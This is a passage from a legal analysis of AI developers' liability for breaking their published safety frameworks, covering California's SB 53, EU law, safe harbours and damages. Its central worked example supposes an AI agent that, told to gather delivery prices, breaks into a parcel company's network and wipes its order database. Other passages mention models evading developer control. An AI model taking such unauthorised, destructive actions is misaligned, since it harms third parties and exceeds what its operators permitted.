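That defence is weakest for loss-of-control risk. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its result. Otherwise, it would have to explain why the assessment was inappropriate or impracticable for a model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI also cannot easily argue that assessing this risk was optional, since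 the statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control.

SB 53 may also apply to the Preparedness Framework. The act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a court could decide that both documents meet that definition. The act also bans misleading statements by OpenAI about how it manages such risks. OpenAI tells the public that it will slow or stop unsafe development "as required per our preparedness framework". If that is untrue, the statement could violate the act, whichever document OpenAI has designated for compliance.

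No court has ruled on either accusation. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In late September it subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state cites unfair competition and nuisance law, but not SB 53, on the cover of its November complaint. As of early December, it does not appear to have sought a penalty under the act.

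### OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California

OpenAI has also made safety commitments directly to California. In October 2025, its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public mission as well as profit. The state's attorney general supervises charities and could have challenged this restructuring because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. He agreed not to, on conditions set out in a memorandum of understanding.

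Under the memorandum, the nonprofit keeps control of the company, and the company's directors must consider only its mission in safety and security decisions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board as an observer.

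These commitments are harder to weaken than a framework, since OpenAI cannot change its agreement with the attorney general on its own. But they mostly specify who makes safety decisions and what those people must consider. A committee that reviewed a model and wrongly approved it would not have broken the agreement. Members of the public also have no obvious way to enforce it, so enforcement depends largely on the attorney general. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 organisations urged him to revisit the deal, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

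### Can an injured person use these statutes?

SB 53 gives an injured person no claim when a developer violates its framework, since only the attorney general can recover penalties and the act provides no damages. Under section 5(c), however, the act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so a developer that fully followed its framework can still lose an ordinary negligence case.

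One of those existing rules may help the injured person. Negligence per se is the doctrine that breaking a safety statute itself counts as a failure of care. In California, section 669 of the Evidence Code makes it a presumption, which applies if:

1. the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
2. the violation caused death or injury to a person or property;
3. the harm resulted from the kind of event the law was meant to prevent; and
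4. the victim belonged to the group the law was meant to protect.

A private rule does not meet the first condition, so before 2026 breaking a framework could at most be evidence of carelessness. SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so breaking one also violates a statute. The developer can still rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

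The patient whose clinic could not open her records would probably fail on the third and fourth conditions. The legislature was concerned with catastrophes, and a single injury is far below its threshold. A hacker who uses a model as a tool also fits the definition poorly, because the model has to act without meaningful human oversight. The argument would be much stronger if agents acting on their own shut down a dozen hospitals and 60 patients were seriously injured.

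The developer would still argue that SB 53 is a transparency act, meant to inform the public and the government rather than protect any particular group. The legislature did write that it intended "to create more transparency", but it added in the same sentence that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, and it required developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. The victims have the better argument on the text, though no court has decided the point. They would also have to establish a duty of care separately, because California courts have held that section 669 does not create one.

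A customer who lost money because a developer broke its framework might also sue under the "unlawful" prong of the Unfair Competition Law, to recover the money or obtain an order requiring the developer to comply. The legislature can rule out such claims, but in SB 53 it only reserved the act's own penalties for the attorney general.

In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence in itself, rather than only raising a presumption of negligence. A claimant would still have to show that the legislature meant the RAISE Act to protect people like them. The act's statement of intent on transparency and due care closely follows California's.

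### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The legislature set these duties, and they bind even providers that have never published a framework.

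The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to writing a framework, defining the levels of risk they will accept, following the framework and reporting to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks as the chapter and serves as the company's public summary of its framework under the code.

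Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A provider that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the act's requirements. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

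Following the code helps a provider demonstrate compliance, but following a harmonised standard would have a stronger effect. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write such a standard and, if it is satisfied with the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a provider following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove otherwise. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet.

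The presumption matters less in a private lawsuit. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of stone that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. But it also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone met the contract's terms.

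### Broken safety requirements and product liability

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

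Under article 10, a court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. This rule resembles section 669 but concerns the state of the product rather than the conduct of its maker. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The manufacturer can rebut all three presumptions.

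A claimant would have to show that the developer broke the AI Act itself, because neither a promise in the developer's framework nor the code of practice is a mandatory requirement. The framework or the code could serve as evidence of what the act required. Courts may disagree about whether the act's duties on systemic risk count as product-safety requirements under the directive, since they mostly involve assessing and managing risk. The disclosure rule might help a claimant more. Under that rule, a developer that did not produce its test records could face a presumption that its model was defective.

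Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used for professional purposes. A clinic that lost money could not claim under it, but its injured patients could. Following a private standard is not a defence. A manufacturer is not liable if the defect resulted from compliance with a legal requirement, and usually not if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time.

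### Safe harbours

Some legislators have used private standards to protect firms instead of binding them. They create a safe harbour, which shields a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business sued for failing to protect personal information has a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST or the ISO 27000 series.

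Texas adopted a narrower version for AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits, among other things, systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk framework. The defence applies to the attorney general's claims under that act, not to an injured person's negligence claim.

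Colorado's 2024 AI act, which aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, offered a comparable defence to firms that corrected their violations and followed NIST's risk framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect and in 2026 appears to have replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, so the defence may never have protected anyone.

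Other proposals would go much further. Under California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against personal injury claims. Fathom, which wants experts to keep the standard of care up to date, supported the bill. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers that publish a model card and the model's design specification immunity from many claims over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for the largest disasters if they published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly.

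SB 53 has a very limited safe harbour. The state may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then choose to follow that rule. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's act. While the bill was pending, OpenAI asked for a broader safe harbour. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds, objects that the company wanted compliance with outside frameworks to replace the state's requirements, leaving California unable to enforce its own standards. The final text avoids this problem because the state chooses the federal rule and can still punish violations.

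The main argument for safe harbours is that they give developers legal certainty. Developers cannot know today which tests a jury will think reasonable in ten years, so they may spend money on lawyers instead of testing. Safe harbours that reward following a demanding standard would also influence companies that tort law cannot deter. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer too small to pay for a disaster would choose the $50 million advanced safety regime over the $10 million basic one if doing so settled its liability.

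The same figures also show the danger of a safe harbour that requires only the basic regime. The developer would spend $10 million on that regime, even where the threat of a negligence verdict would otherwise have led it to choose the advanced one. It would save $40 million, but the expected harm to the public would double from $1 billion to $2 billion.

The standard would therefore have to be strict and stay up to date, which is hard to arrange. Private certifiers compete for developers' business, so they have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Developers also know more than the certifiers, and a standard for frontier models can become outdated within months. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a safe harbour for tugs that followed the custom of their trade would have left the owners of the lost barges without compensation. Merely publishing a framework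 is an especially weak basis for immunity, because the framework can promise very little.

A rebuttable presumption would be safer than immunity. Courts could presume that a developer had taken care if it had recently passed an outside audit, and a claimant could rebut this by showing that the developer knew of a danger the standard did not cover. The audit should check whether the developer had followed its procedures, not only whether it had written them down. Legislators could make the standard expire after a year unless the responsible body renewed it. Developers would get less certainty than they have asked for, but they would still have a reason to follow the standard.

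## What a developer risks by publishing a framework

Suppose a large Californian developer promises in its framework to run a named intrusion test on every new model before release. It also promises to hold back any model that can break into a company's network without human help until its safeguards prevent this. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer skips the test and releases its new model.

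A price-comparison start-up uses the model as an agent, meaning the model carries out tasks on its own. The start-up tells it to collect delivery prices. The agent breaks into a parcel company's systems to find them and wipes the order database in the process. The parcel company, which has never dealt with the developer, spends $3 million restoring its data and loses $37 million in sales.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model seems the stronger of the two, but it depends on a test result the developer never obtained. The developer will say it did not know the model was above the threshold. The parcel company has an advantage most accident victims lack, because the developer probably still has the model and an expert can run the test now. If the model breaks into the test network, it was above the threshold on the day of release. The developer can still object that the expert used better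 methods than anyone had when the model was released.

### Who could sue, and for how much

The amounts in the table are rough estimates for a case in which the start-up pays $600,000 a year under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, and the developer sent 7,200 customers a brochure repeating its promise to test.

| Route | Claimant | What the framework helps to prove | Hardest element | Remedy and likely size |
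|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The start-up | What the developer promised, if the contract refers to the framework | Exclusion clauses and the liability cap | Damages, up to $600,000 |
| Good faith in civil law | A German start-up in the same position | What an honest supplier would have done or disclosed | Showing that the promise was still in force | Damages, possibly above the cap, since German courts strike down many caps in standard terms |
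| Public policy | An engineer dismissed for refusing to release the model | What she refused to do, and why | Finding a statute behind the company's rule | Lost pay and other damages, perhaps $1 million to $3 million |
| Negligence | The parcel company | That the developer knew of the danger and could test for it | Purely financial loss, then causation | Damages, from nothing to $40 million |
| Voluntary undertaking | The parcel company | That the developer took on a protective task | Showing that it did so for someone else, and that this increased the risk | The same |
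| Civil-law tort | A German or Dutch parcel company | What care the developer itself thought necessary | In Germany, damage to a protected interest | Damages, up to the equivalent of $40 million |
| Unfair competition | The attorney general | That the brochure was false | Counting the violations | A court order, and about $9 million at $1,250 per brochure |
| SB 53 | The attorney general | The rule that the developer broke | Any ambiguity in the wording | Up to $1 million per violation |

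The parcel company's claim is the largest but the least certain. The state's claims are smaller, but the state does not have to prove that the skipped test caused the loss. The parcel company cannot bring the state's claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because it never relied on the brochure and the developer took no money from it that a court could return. It could sue the start-up, but few start-ups have $40 million. If the start-up has to pay, it will try to recover the money from the developer, and the cap will limit how much it can get.

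### Changing the facts

If the developer had no framework, the parcel company could still sue for negligence, using competitors' frameworks and the developer's internal emails to show that the danger was well known. But it would not have a framework to cite as evidence that this developer considered this test practicable. In California, a large developer without a framework would also be breaking SB 53.

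A vaguer framework helps the developer most against the state. If it promised only to "test models as appropriate before major releases", the attorney general would struggle to show that the promise was false or that the developer had broken it. The parcel company's case would weaken much less, because the promise would still be evidence that the developer knew its models needed testing.

Now suppose the developer had a stricter framework and followed it, running two intrusion tests that the model passed. No claim based on a broken promise would remain, so the parcel company would have to argue that the tests were poor or out of date. That argument is possible under *The T.J. Hooper* but difficult against a developer that tested more than its competitors. A developer that promises a strict test and only partly completes it is in a worse position, although a jury in a state that follows *Wal-Mart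 v. Wright* could still decide that it did enough.

If the parcel company were in Hamburg, a German court would normally apply German law because the damage occurred there. Lost sales alone are not enough for a claim under section 823. Some German courts have treated wiping data as damage to the disk that holds it, so a company that owns its servers could claim for the data and the resulting lost sales. A company that rents cloud storage doesn't own the disk and would need a narrower argument.

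A company in Rotterdam would have a better chance of recovering all its losses. Dutch law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss, but the claimant must show that the broken rule was meant to protect claimants like it from this kind of harm. A test for the ability to break into company networks fits that condition well.

### Causation, loss, evidence and money

Courts generally treat misuse by a third party as breaking the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the industry's own warnings make that defence harder. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a recent example from Anthropic's filing to sell shares, which warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Companies write such passages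 to protect themselves against investors' lawsuits, but people who are not investors can cite them too.

The parcel company must also show that the test would have prevented its loss. If there was an 80% chance that the test would have exposed the danger, and a 90% chance that the developer would then have held the model back, there was a 72% chance that the test would have stopped the release. That is enough in a civil court, where claimants generally have to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true.

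The result changes if a criminal directed the attack. The developer would argue that the criminal could have used a competitor's model. If that would have worked 35% of the time, the chance that the test would have prevented the loss falls to 47%, and the claim fails. The start-up, by contrast, did not want a break-in and would not have looked for another model to commit one. Causation can therefore be easier to prove when an agent acts on its own, even though the event seems stranger.

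The limit on recovering purely financial loss is probably the biggest obstacle in an American court. If wiping the database counts as damage to property, the parcel company can claim the $3 million and the $37 million that followed from it. Otherwise it may recover nothing. Courts disagree about whether data are property for this purpose.

Claimants also have difficulty getting evidence. The Future of Life Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims "can't prove what they can't see". Kierans and colleagues also blame laboratories' secrecy about testing and governance. The problem is worse in Germany, where courts order a party to hand over only specific documents, than in the United States, where the parcel company could demand test records and question staff under oath.

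Some frameworks make it easier for a claimant to get evidence. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), at least 200 employees receive the company's full risk reports, and an outsider reviews roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A claimant could ask for those documents and question those people.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so a $40 million claim would take 0.03% of it. But if the same agent caused the same loss at 2,000 companies, the total would be $80 billion, and Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Judges might limit its liability before the money ran out. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that they sometimes do this when they consider liability "enormous" or "indeterminate".

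### How developers word their promises

In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers, reports that most developers qualify major steps like pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

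The four largest developers keep flexibility in their frameworks in different ways. The table uses Anthropic's current policy and, for the other three, the versions in METR's comparison. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

| Developer | When it would hold a model back | Who or what decides | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | When it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures | Its own assessment of the evidence | Both conditions depend on them |
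| OpenAI (April 2025) | When a model reaches the "High" threshold and safeguards do not yet "sufficiently" minimise the risk | OpenAI's view of what is sufficient | It may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | When a model reaches a critical capability level and the safety case is not yet adequate | An internal governance body | It wrote in February 2025 that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others did the same |
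| Meta (February 2025) | When a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Meta's own assessment | The model must "uniquely enable" the harm, so a comparable competing model may keep it below the threshold |

Anthropic's promise to delay would be the hardest for a claimant to enforce. It applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that the competitors are safe. In the first case, the promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The parcel company would have to prove what Anthropic knew about its competitors' unreleased models.

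Anthropic is much more definite about procedure. It promises a risk report every three to six months, and will either keep to the safeguards described there or report the changes. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk. This kind of drafting reduces the risk of breaking a promise, but the admissions would help a claimant show that the company knew of the danger.

Anthropic calls its policy "voluntary" and a "living document", and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments". This wording weakens an argument that a customer relied on the goals, but it does not protect a company that publishes a false account of its current safeguards.

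Anthropic also reserves the right to change the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes, so a claimant can at least tell which text applied. SaferAI's researchers found that without such lists, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment.

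Finally, Anthropic keeps some legal obligations out of the policy. The policy gives "catastrophic risk" a plain meaning, and a separate compliance document covers SB 53's definition, partly to keep the policy focused on its main safety measures. OpenAI also uses two documents, and the dispute over which one binds it shows what a developer may gain by separating them.

### Commitments weakened since 2025

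In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under its framework and said it would deal with it through its rules for model behaviour, its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

A month later, Anthropic excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, the level of protection it uses for models that could help amateurs build certain weapons. It reasoned that the main danger came from many users bypassing the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. In July 2026, it also stopped promising the full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

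Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The most important change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with conditions that depend on competitors.

Anthropic gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to provide. One example is the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND, which RAND called "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made little sense to make promises alone "if competitors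 are blazing ahead".

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and promised to match competitors' better ones if the cost was similar. Many outsiders were less forgiving, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes some who concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. This distrust could have a legal effect, because the more widely developers are known to drop promises, the harder it is for a customer to argue that relying on one was reasonable.

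Anthropic has since held back models without having promised to. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause may protect the public as effectively as a promised one, but Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, and a customer or regulator would have little basis for objecting.

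### Does liability make developers promise less?

If courts punish broken promises, developers have a reason to make fewer of them. In a related point about testing, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls relying on liability after the event "in certain respects perverse", because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks. A developer that fears a lawsuit might avoid testing for risks and avoid promising to do so.

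The changes since 2025 do not show that legal risk has led developers to promise less. Anthropic attributed its largest retreat to competition, weak tests and slow governments, and did not mention lawsuits. This evidence is limited, because a company is unlikely to disclose that its lawyers told it to promise less. A cautious lawyer would also recommend the separate documents for legal compliance. Still, competition is enough to explain the retreat, and the threat of a lawsuit was small when developers dropped most of these promises.

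Large developers also cannot avoid the risk by publishing nothing when a statute requires them to publish a framework. This only partly answers the argument that liability discourages disclosure, since a vague document can satisfy SB 53. A rule requiring named tests would do more to stop liability from making frameworks vaguer.

Customers may still push developers to publish. SaferAI's researchers note that a business building a product on a frontier model can use the developer's framework to judge the liability it might inherit. A hospital or bank that has to explain its choice of supplier to its own regulator will want to know which tests the supplier runs. An insurer pricing the risk will want the same information, but it can get it privately and does not need a public promise.

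A developer that publishes no framework also faces risk in court. It has no published record that it considered the danger, while the claimant can show the jury what its competitors promised. The lack of a record would matter most in Germany, where a manufacturer may have to prove that it took care.

### What it costs to skip the test

This example uses assumed figures to show how much a promise might change the developer's decision. The intrusion test costs $1.5 million, including the delay. Skipping it creates a 5% chance of a $40 million loss that the test would have prevented. That is an expected harm of $2 million, so under the Hand formula a careful developer would run the test. The victim would win 15% of the time if the framework were vague and 30% of the time if the developer had promised this test by name. If the developer broke the named promise, the state would have a 30% chance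 of collecting $10 million, $9 million of it for the brochures and $1 million under SB 53.

| Expected cost of skipping the test | Vague framework | Named test promised |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's claim | 5% × 15% × $40 million = $0.3 million | 5% × 30% × $40 million = $0.6 million |
| State's claim | $0 | 30% × $10 million = $3 million |
| Total | $0.3 million | $3.6 million |

Skipping the test saves the developer $1.2 million if its framework is vague, but costs it $2.1 million if the framework promises that test by name. Nearly all of the difference comes from state enforcement, so naming the test would add little deterrence if the attorney general never investigated such promises. The victim's claim alone would not persuade the developer to run the test in either case.

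The same figures support the chilling argument. A developer that expects to break the promise in one release out of ten, through haste or error, pays an expected $330,000 per release for making it. If a contract worth $20 million in profit were at stake, the promise would cover that cost by raising the chance of winning the contract by less than two percentage points. A developer without large customers would have reason to leave the promise out.

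A developer can also avoid the consequences of breaking a promise by deleting it before the release. It would then have to justify the change publicly under SB 53, and customers who still have the brochure could say that it misled them, but these consequences are much milder than those of breaking the promise. Current law therefore does more to make developers keep their promises than to stop them from withdrawing inconvenient ones.

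### What strict liability would change

Courts impose strict liability, which applies even to careful defendants, for abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this rule could conceivably cover frontier models, but courts rarely add new activities and usually do not apply the rule to products that have left the maker's control.

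The Future of Life Institute wants legislatures to act instead. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to its customers. Victims would still have to prove causation, so courts would have to consider whether a criminal could have used another model.

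The parcel company would normally get nothing under this bill, which covers only harm that reaches 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months. If the company's whole $40 million loss counted as property damage, at least 26 companies would have to lose the same amount in a year to exceed $1 billion. If only the $3 million spent on restoring data counted, it would take 334 companies.

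For disasters above the threshold, the developer would be liable whether or not it had promised the test. Publishing a framework would therefore add little to its liability, and the argument that liability discourages publication would be much weaker. Punitive damages and government penalties could still depend on what the developer had promised and knew.

Extending strict liability to smaller losses might not change the developer's decision. If it raised the victim's chance of winning to 60% in the assumed case, the expected cost of skipping the test would be $1.2 million, still less than the test would cost. The state's penalties for breaking a named promise would matter more.

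The institute's other proposal, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would help the parcel company more. It would treat frontier models as products and require courts to consider whether the developer had tested the model reasonably before release. Developers would have to keep test records for six years, and a court could presume that any missing records would have counted against them. Because these rules would apply whatever the developer had published, developers would gain less by staying silent. Following a voluntary standard would not by itself be a defence. The parcel company would probably still have to show that its loss was not purely financial, because the bill leaves that question to existing state law.

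OpenAI has backed a bill that takes the opposite approach, the Illinois safe-harbour bill SB 3444, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill's thresholds for death, injury and property damage are close to those in the institute's catastrophic-harm bill. Neither bill would normally cover a $40 million loss, so the parcel company would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.
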